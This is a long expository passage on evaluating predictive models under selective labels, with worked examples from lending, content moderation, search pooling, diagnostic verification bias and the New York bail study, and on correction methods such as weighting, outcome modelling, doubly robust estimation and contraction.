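A lender's model can affect the population as well as the labels, because a loan changes the borrower's finances and therefore the features the lender scores next time. Performative prediction, introduced by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020, studies models that change the population they are applied to. The operator deploys a model, retrains it on the resulting population, deploys the result, and repeats. A model is *stable* if retraining on the population it produces would leave it unchanged. If the loss function is well behaved and the population responds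 weakly enough to changes in the model, this process converges to a stable model.

The convergence result assumes that the operator sees every label. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, instead let the operator see the label Y only where the score reaches a threshold. They show that retraining on accepted cases can then go as far wrong as the parameter range allows, even when the model has no effect on the population.

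In their example, each applicant has one feature x, which is −1 for 90% of them and 1 for the other 10%, and everyone would repay. The model's score is θx, with θ between 0 and some maximum B, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. With every label available, the best choice is θ = 0, because a larger θ lowers the predicted repayment probability for the 90%. But once the lender deploys any θ above zero, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so a larger θ fits the observed labels better, and the next retraining sets θ to B. The lender then rejects 90% of applicants with the greatest confidence the model can express, although all of them would have repaid.

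The model in this example is unrealistically crude because it has no intercept and, at its best, predicts 50% for everybody. A lender with a richer model would have predicted repayment for everyone. The example proves that the convergence guarantee fails without the missing labels, but it does not show how often it fails badly.

Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, using US credit scores and repayment rates. The model was a logistic regression with a penalty for scoring Black and white applicants differently on average. The lender accepted anyone whose predicted repayment probability was at least 50%. After each round, an applicant's credit score rose if their true chance of repayment was above 50% and fell if it was below. The change was larger when the model's prediction was higher. They retrained the model 400 times, using several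 methods, and measured how far each method's final model was from the stable model that a lender who had every applicant's label would reach.

Retraining only on accepted applicants ended further away than the proposed method did. Pooling the last three rounds of accepted applicants made almost no difference. A doubly robust estimator, which combines weighting with a model of the missing outcomes, diverged. It requires overlap, meaning that every applicant has some chance of being accepted, and a strict threshold rules this out.

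Their method uses the features of rejected applicants, which the lender does have. It assumes that the repayment probability changes no faster than some rate L between similar applicants. The known repayment probabilities of the nearest accepted applicants then limit a rejected applicant's probability to a range, and the lender trains against roughly the worst case within that range. In the simulation, the ranges were about 0.1 wide after a few rounds and 0.08 by the end. The final model had nearly the same loss as one trained with every label, and its parameters were 0.212 from the stable ones.

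The method can't learn L from the applicants the model accepts, because two populations can be identical among those applicants and differ among the rest. The main results assume that the lender knows L. When the researchers instead estimated it from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.287, while the true value was 0.15. With this estimate, the distance rose to 0.363, still lower than for any other method, and the loss rose by only 0.001. So the method worked without an exact value of L, but it still needed some loans that the model hadn't chosen.

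### Comparing a new model with the incumbent

Suppose the platform in the 10,000-post example builds a second classifier and tests it on the posts that moderators have already read. Like the incumbent, the new classifier flags 500 posts. The incumbent also flagged 350 of these, of which 330 are violations. It passed over the other 150, of which 120 are violations. The new classifier is better on both recall and precision, but the test on the platform's labels gives a different result.

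| | Incumbent | New classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True recall | 67% | 75% |
| True precision | 80% | 90% |
| Recall on posts that moderators read | 100% | 83% |
| Precision on posts that moderators read | 80% | 94% |
| Precision if unread posts count as harmless | 80% | 66% |

No new classifier could beat the incumbent's recall on these labels, because the incumbent flagged every violation in them. Which classifier has the higher precision also depends on how the evaluation handles unread posts.

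When two classifiers give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so only the posts they disagree on, here 300, affect the difference in their error rates. Moderators read the 150 posts that only the incumbent flagged, and the new classifier is correct on 80 of them and wrong on 70, a net gain of 10. Moderators read none of the 150 that only the new classifier flagged, where it is correct on 120 and wrong on 30, a net gain of 90. Nine tenths of the new classifier's advantage is therefore in posts without labels. The platform could measure the full difference by having moderators read those 150 posts too.

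In lending, the equivalent of these posts is applicants whom the old scorecard rejected but a new one would accept. Most studies of reject inference have tested it on accepted applicants instead, and Kozodoi and colleagues found that this gives misleading results.

### Pooling in search evaluation

Researchers who evaluate search engines have dealt with this comparison problem for decades. To score a search engine, they need to know which documents are relevant to each query, but nobody can read half a million documents each time. A random sample wouldn't help, because relevant documents are so rare that a sample small enough to read would be expected to contain none (*Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic*, 2021).

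The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations, was the first to use pooling to choose which documents to label. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the procedure. Each participating system returns a ranked list, the organisers combine the top documents from a set of these lists, and assessors judge every document in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant one among them.

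*BEIR* (2021), a benchmark for search models, includes a direct measurement of the harm on TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers on the coronavirus. Assessors had never seen 6.4% of the top ten results from BM25, a standard method that matches the words of the query. The share was 14.4% for ANCE, a neural model that compares texts by numerical representations of their content, and 31.8% for TAS-B, a similar model. The researchers then judged the 980 unseen query-document pairs without knowing which model had retrieved which. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant documents near the top of the first ten.

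| Model | Unjudged results in top ten | Original score | Score after judging them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 6.4% | 0.656 | 0.668 |
| ANCE | 14.4% | 0.654 | 0.735 |
| TAS-B | 31.8% | 0.481 | 0.555 |
| ColBERT (neural) | 12.4% | 0.677 | 0.735 |

ANCE went from level with BM25 to clearly ahead of it. Many systems had contributed to the TREC-COVID pool, but they evidently favoured documents that shared words with the query.

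Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, measured the effect of leaving systems out of the pool. They had a language model judge everything that 11 search systems retrieved on four collections. Then, for each of six families of systems in turn, they counted the documents that only that family had found as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID this reversed the order of 10 pairs of systems and lowered one score by as much as 0.055. It reversed 8 pairs on a collection of financial questions, 1 on a second financial collection, and none on a collection of general questions, where the families' results overlapped more. Judging the new documents whenever a system joined the pool removed all 19 reversals.

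A test like this can reveal that a pool is unfair, but passing it doesn't prove that the pool is fair. The test treats a system already in the collection as if it were new, and a truly new system may retrieve documents unlike any that the existing ones do. Voorhees and colleagues make this point about all checks that rely on the systems available when the collection was built.

The gaps in the labels can be very large. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026) used two debating language models to judge passages that 25 search systems had retrieved from seven collections. People decided the cases on which the models disagreed. The original collections marked 6,976 passages as relevant, and this process found another 29,824. Adding them changed the rank of 20 of the 25 systems. The procedure was about 95% accurate in a test against expert labels, so some of the additions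 are probably wrong, but errors at that rate wouldn't account for a fivefold increase.

Missing relevance judgements don't always change how search systems rank against each other. Voorhees and colleagues tested three neural models on a TREC collection from 1999, built before such models existed. Professional assessors judged 3,842 new documents, retrieved by these models and by older systems that had not contributed to the original pool of documents for judging. Only 158 (4%) were relevant, and adding the new judgements barely changed the ranking of 134 sets of search results (rank correlation above 0.99). The original pool was unusually thorough. It combined the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of results, including several that people had produced by searching interactively, and assessors had judged 86,830 documents for 50 queries.

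The number of unjudged results is also a poor guide to how unfair a comparison is. *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) examined a collection of arguments on which BM25 had beaten the neural models. More than half of every model's top ten results were unjudged, and the researchers suspected a bias towards word matching. When they judged the missing documents, some neural models gained more than others, but BM25 still came first. The covariance identity implies that unfairness depends on how each system's losses relate to labelling, which a count of unjudged results doesn't measure.

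### Actions that change the outcome

In the examples so far, the action hid an outcome without changing it. Skipping a sodium test doesn't change the patient's sodium level, and ranking a document higher doesn't make it more relevant. Other actions change the predicted outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and 20 have a heart attack. Every patient has a label, but the model again looks worse than it is, because treatment prevented heart attacks and so lowered the measured precision from 60% to 20%.

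Collecting more labels can't correct this figure, because the records aren't missing any outcomes. The evaluator wanted to know what would have happened without treatment, and nobody observed that for any of the 100 patients. Withholding treatment from some of them at random would reveal it for those patients, but some might then have heart attacks that treatment would have prevented. Withholding an alert about a redundant blood test carries much less risk.

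Doctors may withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether recovery was possible. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) treats this as a selective-labels problem, in which treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. Doctors base those decisions on the same prognosis that the model is meant to support, and perhaps on bedside observations that are missing from the data.

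## Correcting the estimate when selection depends on recorded information

When labelling depends only on recorded information and every kind of case has some chance of being labelled, an evaluator can estimate the target risk from the labelled cases. The evaluator can give more weight to under-represented kinds of case or predict the losses on the unlabelled cases, and many newer methods do both.

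The features X used for the correction can include information the model never received. In the electrocardiogram study by Schubert and colleagues, for instance, an evaluator with records of the patients' symptoms and blood tests could include them in X.

### Inverse probability weighting

If a certain kind of case has a 10% chance of getting a label, each labelled case of that kind stands in for about ten cases in the deployment population. Inverse probability weighting therefore counts it ten times. The estimated target risk is

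(1/N) Σ S · L / π(X),

where the sum covers all N cases and the unlabelled ones contribute zero.

This estimate is unbiased if the evaluator knows π(x) and it is never zero. Among all cases with features x, the average of S · L is π(x) · E[L | X = x, S = 1], because only labelled cases contribute. When selection depends only on recorded information, labelled and unlabelled cases with the same features have the same average loss, so this equals π(x) · E[L | X = x]. Dividing by π(x) leaves E[L | X = x], and averaging that over the whole population gives E[L]. If π(x) is zero for some kind of case, no labelled cases of that kind exist to count more heavily, and the method fails.

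We can calculate these weights for the 500-patient screening study described earlier, which comes from Angel Cronin and Andrew Vickers's 2008 paper *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Doctors biopsied 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, so each of those 75 has a weight of 100/75, or 1.33. They biopsied 40 of the 400 with normal scans, so each of those 40 has a weight of 10.

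| | Biopsied, disease | Biopsied, no disease | Weight | Estimated total with disease | Estimated total without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 50 | 25 | 1.33 | 67 | 33 |
| Normal scan | 5 | 35 | 10 | 50 | 350 |

These totals give the corrected figures quoted earlier, a sensitivity of 57% (67 out of 117) and a specificity of 91% (350 out of 383). Weighting also lowers the scan's estimated overall error rate from 26% to 17%.

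The weights in this example add up to exactly 500 because they come from the actual numbers of biopsies. When the weights come from probabilities fixed in advance, their sum can differ from N by chance. Suppose a lottery gave each patient with a normal scan a 10% chance of a biopsy, and 50 patients were selected instead of the expected 40. The weights would then add up to 600. If the scan were wrong about everybody, dividing by N would give an error rate of 120%, while dividing by the sum of the weights would give the correct 100%.

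Dividing by the sum of the weights introduces some bias, because the numerator and denominator both vary by chance, but the bias disappears as the number of labels grows. The resulting estimate is usually more precise. For a loss of 0 or 1 in large samples, it is less precise only when the heavily weighted cases have less than half the overall error rate.

### Predicting the unobserved losses

Begg and Greenes's 1983 correction gives the same figures by a different calculation. It assumes that patients with the same scan result have the same rate of disease whether or not they had a biopsy. Two thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had the disease, so the method adds two thirds of the 25 who had no biopsy, or about 17 patients. Of the biopsied patients with normal scans, 12.5% had the disease, so it adds 12.5% of the 360 who had no biopsy, or 45 patients. The estimated number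 of patients with the disease is then 67 among those with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal scans.

Arifin, Yusof and Nadaroglu (2025), in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling for binary diagnostic*, compared the two methods in simulations where 80% of patients who tested positive and 40% of those who tested negative had the definitive test. The two methods gave identical point estimates in every setting. With a true sensitivity of 30% and 1,000 patients, their estimates averaged 30%, while using the verified patients alone gave about 46%.

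But the correction can overshoot if doctors chose patients for biopsy because of unrecorded symptoms. If only 2.5% of the 360 unbiopsied patients with normal scans had the disease, sensitivity would be about 83%, which is closer to the uncorrected estimate of 91% than to the corrected estimate of 57%.

Outcome modelling extends Begg and Greenes's idea to any number of features. The evaluator fits a model m(X) that predicts the loss from the features, using labelled cases, and then averages its predictions over everyone:

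(1/N) Σ m(X).

For a yes-or-no outcome, estimating η(X), the probability that Y is positive, is often easier. The predicted loss is then η(X) times the loss if the outcome is positive, plus (1 − η(X)) times the loss if it is negative. The evaluator should estimate η separately, because reusing the scores of the model under test only gives the error rate those scores imply, which can be very low for a model that is confidently wrong.

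With a single test with two possible results, weighting and outcome modelling need only simple proportions and give the same answer. With many features, the evaluator has to model either the labelling probability π or the loss, and the two methods can give different answers. Errors in a labelling model affect the estimate most where π is small, because a case with an estimated probability of 1% gets twice the weight of one with 2%. Outcome models are also least reliable there, because they have few labelled cases to learn from.

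### The doubly robust estimator

A doubly robust estimator uses both models:

(1/N) Σ [m(X) + (S / π(X)) · (L − m(X))].

The evaluator starts with the predicted loss m(X) for every case. For labelled cases, the prediction error is L − m(X). Dividing this error by π(X) weights it to also represent the errors on similar unlabelled cases, so the estimate corrects the predictions by their average error.

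Suppose the evaluator uses an estimate π̂ in place of the true π. Among cases with features x, a share π(x) gets labels, so the average of the bracketed expression is m(x) + (π(x)/π̂(x)) · (E[L | X = x] − m(x)). Subtracting the true average loss leaves

bias at x = (π(x)/π̂(x) − 1) · (E[L | X = x] − m(x)).

The left-hand factor is the error in the labelling model, and the right-hand factor is the error in the outcome model. If either error is zero everywhere, the bias is zero.

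For example, suppose cases of one kind have a 10% chance of being labelled and a true error rate of 20%. The evaluator mistakenly estimates the labelling probability at 12.5% and predicts an error rate of 15%. Weighting alone gives 16%, and outcome modelling alone gives 15%. The doubly robust estimate is 15 + 0.8 × 5 = 19%, which is only 1 percentage point too low.

When the outcome model and the labelling model are both wrong, the doubly robust estimator can do worse than one of them alone. If the evaluator estimated the labelling probability at 2% instead of 12.5%, the doubly robust estimate would be 15 + 5 × 5 = 40%, while the outcome model would still give 15%. The name "doubly robust" can also suggest more protection than the method provides, because both models assume that selection depends only on recorded information. If that assumption is false, perfecting both models won't remove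 the bias.

If the evaluator knows π because a random draw decided who got a label, as with the withheld alerts described earlier, even a poor outcome model causes no bias. A good one makes the estimate more precise because the prediction errors vary less than the losses do. (Prediction-powered inference uses the same idea to combine human labels with machine judgements.)

Ulichney and Coston show why the product form suits flexible machine-learning models, whose errors often shrink slowly as cases are added. Their guarantee requires each fitted model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. At 10,000 cases that threshold is about 0.1, and the product of two errors of that size is 0.01, about the size of the ordinary sampling error. The evaluator also has to fit the models on different cases from those used in the average; otherwise the models can fit the noise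 in the losses they are supposed to correct.

### When few missed cases turn up

In the 500-patient example, each diseased patient whom doctors found among the normal scans counts as ten. Cronin and Vickers varied the number found in the 40 biopsies:

| Diseased patients found among 40 biopsied with normal scans | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sensitivity | 57% | 63% | 69% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

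Finding one diseased patient instead of two, a different result for a single patient in 500, raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. The 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 40 runs from 4% to 27%, which would allow a sensitivity anywhere from roughly 38% to 80% even if the results for abnormal scans were exact. Specificity hardly changes, at 91% with five diseased patients found and 92% with one.

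They then simulated a screening study of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the disease, with a true AUROC of 0.750. About 10% of the patients had the definitive test, ranging from 0.6% of those with the lowest scores to 34% of those with the highest. Only the score affected who was tested, so the assumption behind the correction held exactly. In one dataset, 99 diseased patients scored below the median. Five random rounds of testing found between zero and four of them, and the corrected AUROC ranged from 0.550 to 0.852.

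The corrected AUROC averaged 0.758 over 2,000 repetitions, so it had little bias. But the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.577 to 0.860, compared with 0.728 to 0.774 if everyone had the definitive test. Cronin and Vickers compare the corrected estimate's precision to that of a fully verified study with 100 patients. Nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 77% of the time.

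More verification helps only if it includes patients with low scores. When the researchers kept verification at 10% of patients but spread it fairly evenly over all scores, the estimates ranged from 0.677 to 0.820 and the intervals contained the true value 93% of the time. When they instead verified 60% of patients but almost nobody in the lowest 30% of scores, the overlap was worse, so the estimates ranged from 0.552 to 0.819 and coverage fell to 67%.

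The intervals came from bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the patients in the study and recalculates the estimate. Resampling can't reproduce kinds of missed case that the study never found. Cronin and Vickers give the example of a cervical-cancer study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Of its 435 participants, 122 had the definitive examination, which found no disease in anyone who had tested negative. Every bootstrap sample would therefore also give 100%, but one missed case would have reduced the estimate to 70%.

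The correction is much more stable when a study finds more missed cases. In the heart-scan study mentioned earlier, doctors found 32 missed cases, and the corrected sensitivity was 65%. It would have been 68% if they had found 25, and 62% if they had found 40.

Different methods can give the same point estimate but different uncertainty around it. Arifin and colleagues reanalysed a study of a breast-cancer test that shines light through the tissue. Only 88 of the 900 patients had a biopsy. Begg and Greenes's method and weighting both reduced the estimated sensitivity from 79% to 29%, but the 95% interval was 13% to 45% with Begg and Greenes's formula and 18% to 55% with weighting and the bootstrap.

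Small groups are more likely when several tests determine who gets verified. In *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures when comparing multiple screening*, Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) extended Begg and Greenes's method to a prostate-cancer study in which 403 men had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a PSA test. Men who tested positive on any of the three were offered a biopsy. The researchers grouped the men by which of the eight possible combinations of results they had, then applied the cancer rate observed in each group to its unbiopsied men. This raised the MRI scan's estimated specificity from 51% to 79%, while its sensitivity stayed at about 88%.

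That sensitivity depends heavily on one man. Of the 221 men who tested negative on all three, only he had a biopsy, because separate software had flagged something in his scan. He didn't have clinically significant cancer, so the method assumed that none of the other 220 did either. If he had, it would have assigned cancer to all 221, and MRI's estimated sensitivity would have been about 7%. Day and colleagues consider the method valid for these data because at least one such man had a biopsy. One biopsy is enough to calculate an estimate, but it is very weak evidence about the other 220 men. Day and colleagues also note the general recommendation to verify a random share of people who test negative.

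### PSA testing as a check on the correction

In 2003 Punglia and colleagues applied Begg and Greenes's correction to a PSA screening study in which 705 of 6,691 men had a biopsy. They reported a corrected AUROC of 0.86 for men under 60. Cronin and Vickers inferred from the published curves that the biopsies had found no cancer in men under 60 with a PSA level below 0.9 ng/ml. They calculated that finding one such cancer would have lowered the corrected AUROC to 0.78. They estimated that about 2,300 men under 60 had PSA levels that low, and that well over 100 of them had cancer.

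The second estimate used data from the Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial, which recommended a biopsy to all cancer-free participants after seven years, whatever their PSA level. Ankerst, Chi and colleagues analysed 8,575 men in the trial's placebo group in *Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen in men with an initial PSA level* (2005). Of these men, 5,587 (65.2%) had at least one biopsy. The AUROC was 0.678 overall and 0.699 for men under 70, both far below 0.86.

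The two studies covered different men, so the difference between their results doesn't directly measure the correction's error. The trial admitted only men aged 55 or older whose PSA was at most 3.0 ng/ml at the start. This excluded men whose cancers PSA would have detected most easily, which probably lowered the AUROC. The AUROC also depended on which cancers were counted, and was 0.782 for detecting only those of Gleason grade 7 or above, which are more aggressive. Still, the trial suggests that the estimate of 0.86 was too high. That estimate was also imprecise, since one more cancer could have lowered it to 0.78.

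### Correcting for selection and a new population together

A hospital that is considering a model developed elsewhere may have no outcomes of its own for evaluating it. The original hospital has outcomes only for the patients its doctors tested, and its patients may differ from the new hospital's. Ulichney and Coston estimate the model's risk at the new hospital by correcting for both the selective testing and the difference in patients at once.

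The method makes four assumptions:

- At the original hospital, labelling is on recorded information.
- Patients with the same recorded features have the same chance of each outcome at both hospitals.
- Every kind of patient at the original hospital has some chance of a label.
- No kind of patient is vastly more common at the new hospital than at the original one.

The recorded data can't test either of the assumptions about outcomes, and can only partly test the one about labelling chances.

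To write the estimator, pool the n patients from both hospitals. Let T be 1 for patients at the new hospital and 0 for those at the original one, and let ρ be the new hospital's share of the pooled patients. S is 0 for everyone at the new hospital, so π(X) is now the chance that a pooled patient with features X both comes from the original hospital and has a label. Let g(X) be the chance that such a patient comes from the new hospital. The estimate is

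(1/n) Σ [(T/ρ) · m(X) + (S/π(X)) · (g(X)/ρ) · (L − m(X))].

The part with T averages the predicted loss over the new hospital's patients. The rest corrects those predictions using labelled patients from the original hospital. It gives more weight to types of patients who are rarely labelled and to patients who resemble those at the new hospital.

Ulichney and Coston tested this on eICU, a database of more than 200,000 intensive-care admissions at American hospitals. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others, whose patients differed in age and ethnicity. In one set of experiments, they kept the real patients but simulated the outcomes and the labelling, so they knew the true error. In these simulations, older patients were at higher risk and less likely to have a label, and the overall labelling rate stayed near 30%.

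Across the three new hospitals, the combined estimator had the least bias. Correcting only for differences between the old and new patients overstated the error, and the overstatement grew as labelling depended more on patients' features. Correcting only for selective labels gave about the right estimate when the new patients resembled the old ones, but a biased one at the other hospitals. Weighting for both problems without an outcome model was also biased.

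The advantage was less clear in root-mean-square error, which includes random variation as well as bias. Correcting only for the different patients did about as well as the combined estimator at one hospital, as did correcting only for selective labels at another. At the third, the results were too uncertain to show which estimator had the lowest error. Each setting had only 20 simulated runs.

The researchers also used real outcomes from four laboratory measurements, including troponin I and blood oxygen, which were available only if a doctor had ordered the test. For BNP, a marker of strain on the heart, the unadjusted estimate was much lower than the combined estimate at two of the new hospitals. Nobody knows the true error, so these results show that the choice of method matters but not which method is right. The assumption that selection depends only on recorded information is also hard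 to believe here, because the features were mainly age, sex, ethnicity, body size and type of intensive-care unit, and doctors surely order heart tests for other reasons too.

In separate simulations, Ulichney and Coston broke each assumption in turn:

| What they changed | What happened |
|---|---|
| An unrecorded factor affected both labelling and outcomes | Every method became more biased. The combined estimator and weighting for both problems did best while the violation was mild or moderate |
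| The same features implied different outcomes in the new population | Every method became more biased, but those two did better than the rest |
| One extreme of the original population had no labels | The combined estimator stayed unbiased, while correcting only for selective labels became biased |
| Some of the new population lay far from the original one | The combined estimator had the least bias and the lowest root-mean-square error |

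The good result without labels at one extreme may not hold elsewhere, because the combined estimator averages over the new population. Missing labels matter little if few new cases resemble the unlabelled ones, but a platform that reviews only flagged posts has no labels for most of the cases it wants to know about.

### What reject inference assumes

What lenders call reject inference is often a form of outcome modelling. In the simplest version, extrapolation, the lender fits a model of default to accepted applicants and uses it to fill in the missing outcomes of rejected ones. A variant called augmentation reweights the accepted applicants instead, as *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* explains. Extrapolation assumes that selection depends only on recorded information and that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance, as Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova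 (2021) set out in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*.

Extrapolation assumes that rejected applicants would have defaulted as often as accepted applicants with the same recorded features. If the lender applied a strict cutoff, no accepted applicants have the same features as the rejected ones. The lender must then also assume that the pattern above the cutoff continues below it. For instance, if default rates among accepted applicants are 2%, 3% and 4% in three successively lower score bands, a straight line predicts 5% in the next band, but a steepening curve could predict 10%. The lender can't tell from the accepted loans which is right.

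There may also be very few defaults to learn from. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, of which 169 defaulted. Extrapolating to the other 5,780 applicants would rely on those 169 defaults, all among people the bank had considered relatively safe. The paper also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that repeatedly retraining a model with reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall collapses, which is possible because defaults are rare.

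Reject inference, which fills in the missing outcomes of rejected applicants, does not create new evidence for testing a model. A lender that tests a scorecard on inferred outcomes is comparing it with another model fitted to the same accepted applicants, and the two may share mistakes. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) says the practical benefit of reject inference is still questionable. It adds that when selection depends on the missing outcome, the method relies entirely on expert judgement, which the lender can no longer test.

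Lenders can sometimes get information about rejected applicants from elsewhere. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) follows applicants' credit reports after the decision. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan product on their report, and rejected applicants had higher default rates across products. Using these reports replaces part of the extrapolation with observed behaviour, but it still assumes that someone's record on other debts indicates how they would have handled the loan they didn't get.

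### Comparing error rates between groups

Evaluators often want to know whether a model makes more errors for one group of people than for another. Selection can make error rates appear to differ when they don't, or hide a real difference, because the covariance between loss and labelling can differ between groups.

Suppose a platform's classifier handles equal numbers of posts in two languages. In each language, half the posts are easy, with a 5% error rate, and half are hard, with a 25% error rate, so the true error rate is 15% in both. Reviewers label half of all posts in language A. In language B, they label half of the easy posts but only 10% of the hard ones, perhaps because few reviewers speak language B well.

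| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 15% | 15% |
| Labelled posts only | 15% | 8.3% |
| Weighted by difficulty, ignoring language | 17.5% | 10% |
| Weighted by difficulty and language | 15% | 15% |

The labelled posts make the classifier look almost twice as good in language B. Weighting by difficulty alone doesn't fix the comparison, because it uses the overall labelling rate for hard posts, 30%, which is wrong for both languages. The labelling model therefore has to include language, even if the classifier does not use it. A lower labelling rate in one language would cause no bias if reviewers picked posts at random within each language, though the estimate for that language would be less precise.

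Coston and colleagues studied comparisons between groups using 7,414 personal-loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of applications but received 19.7% of funded loans, which implies funding rates of about 41% for them and 46% for everyone else.

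The researchers simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real data, so that every application had an outcome. They then trained scoring models in several ways and tested each on all applicants and on funded applicants alone. They measured disparity as the difference in average predicted risk between applicants from disadvantaged regions and other applicants.

Testing on funded applicants alone understated this disparity for every method. It also overstated AUROC for models trained only on funded applicants and for models trained with a reweighting method. When tested on everyone, models trained with extrapolated outcomes had a higher AUROC than all the models trained only on funded applicants. The simulation favoured extrapolation, however, because both funding and default depended only on recorded features. In the real data, an application counted as funded only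 if the applicant also accepted the bank's terms, and applicants may accept or decline for reasons the bank never records.

Labelled cases contain no information about some measures of fairness. One common measure, equality of opportunity, compares the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender accepts in each group. Among accepted applicants this share is 100% in every group, so the measured gap is always zero. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated lending with three algorithms that were meant to limit unfairness but measured it only among accepted applicants. Their true gaps were between 0.30 and 0.41, compared with 0.38 for an algorithm that ignored fairness and maximised the lender's reward.

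Predicting the missing outcomes makes the gap measurable, but errors in the predictions can distort it. If the measure is the difference between two groups' true repayment rates, the distortion is

r₁ε₁ − r₀ε₀,

where r is the share of a group that the lender rejects and ε is the average amount by which the predictions overstate repayment among those rejected. Suppose the predictions are 10 percentage points too high in both groups, and the lender rejects 60% of one group and 20% of the other. The estimated repayment rates will be 6 points too high for the first group and 2 points too high for the second. The estimated difference is then wrong by 4 points, even though the predictions are equally wrong for both groups.

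Valdrighi and colleagues designed a lending algorithm that limits this distortion. It fits its outcome model with inverse probability weights and accepts some applicants it would otherwise reject, so the accepted and rejected groups overlap more. In the simulation, the true gap in equality of opportunity fell to 0.03, compared with 0.05 for an algorithm that could see every label. The lender's reward was about a quarter lower than with the algorithm that ignored fairness. A version that always rejected applicants with less than a 25% chance of acceptance kept the gap to 0.05, even though this violated the overlap condition for those applicants.

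## Using differences between decision-makers when some information is unrecorded

Weighting and outcome modelling both fail when a judge or doctor acts on a sign of risk that is missing from the data. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of gang tattoos, which a judge can see in court but which are not recorded in the dataset.

Suppose 100 young defendants have identical records, and 20 of them have a tattoo that the judge sees but the records omit. If released, 10% of those without the tattoo would fail to appear in court, compared with 60% of those with it. The judge detains the 20 with tattoos and releases the other 80, of whom 8 fail to appear. An evaluator who weights each of the 80 by 100/80 gets a failure rate of 10%, but the rate would have been 20% if the judge had released everyone. No weighting based on the records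 can correct this error, because the released and detained defendants have the same records but different risks of failing to appear.

A defendant whom one judge detains might have gone free under a more lenient one. If a court assigns cases to judges as if at random, the judges' caseloads should be alike on average in every respect, including unrecorded details such as tattoos. The defendants whom the lenient judge releases then show how some of the people whom stricter judges detain would have behaved if released.

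### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* introduced contraction, a procedure based on this idea:

1. Take a set of cases that the court assigned to judges as if at random.
2. Find the judge with the highest release rate.
3. Sort the people whom that judge released by the model's predicted risk.
4. Move the riskiest of them to detention, one by one, until the release rate for the judge's whole caseload falls to a chosen target.
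5. Count the failures among the people who are still released, and divide by the whole caseload.

For example, suppose the most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 people, and 180 of them fail to appear. To reach a release rate of 70%, the evaluator removes the 200 released people whom the model ranks riskiest. If 90 of those 200 failed to appear, 90 failures remain, which is 9% of the caseload.

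The evaluator compares this with judges who release 70% of similar caseloads. If one of them released 700 of 1,000 people and 120 failed to appear, the failure rate is 12%. Detaining a random 200 of the 900 people the lenient judge released would have prevented about 40 failures and left a rate of 14%. The stricter judge therefore does better than chance but worse than the model. All these rates count detained people as non-failures, so any extra detention lowers the rate, and the comparison is fair only at equal release rates.

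Contraction does not require guessing missing outcomes. The evaluator only moves people from release to detention, so everyone still released at the end was actually released and has a known outcome.

However, the 9% is the failure rate of a combined policy, in which the lenient judge detains 100 people and another 200 are detained based on the model's ranking. A model working alone might have released some of the judge's 100. Suppose it would have released 30 of them and detained 30 other people, 8 of whom had failed to appear. The failure rate would then be 8.2% if none of the newly released people failed to appear and 11.2% if they all did. Contraction can't determine the true rate within that range.

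Contraction tests whether using the model's ranking would lead to better decisions, but it doesn't estimate the model's target risk or its sensitivity over all defendants. The usual performance measures don't show whether decisions would improve. In New York, Kleinberg and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.707 among released defendants, but they point out that even a very accurate model couldn't improve on judges who already sorted defendants perfectly, and that a weak one could improve on judges who released people at random.

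### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues had data on 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. They set aside 203,338 cases for a final test, trained a model on 443,751 of the rest and tested it on the remaining 110,938. The model used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court.

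New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. The study calls this outcome "crime", so its main crime figures for New York measure missed court dates.

A defendant's judge in the city depends on who is working when the case comes up, not on a lottery. The researchers therefore compared cases only within the same borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, reasoning that defendants in a Brooklyn courthouse on one February Monday are much like those on the next. Within these groups, defendants' average recorded characteristics didn't appear to be related to how lenient their judges were. The comparison used the 577 groups with at least five judges, which averaged 909 cases and 12.9 judges each.

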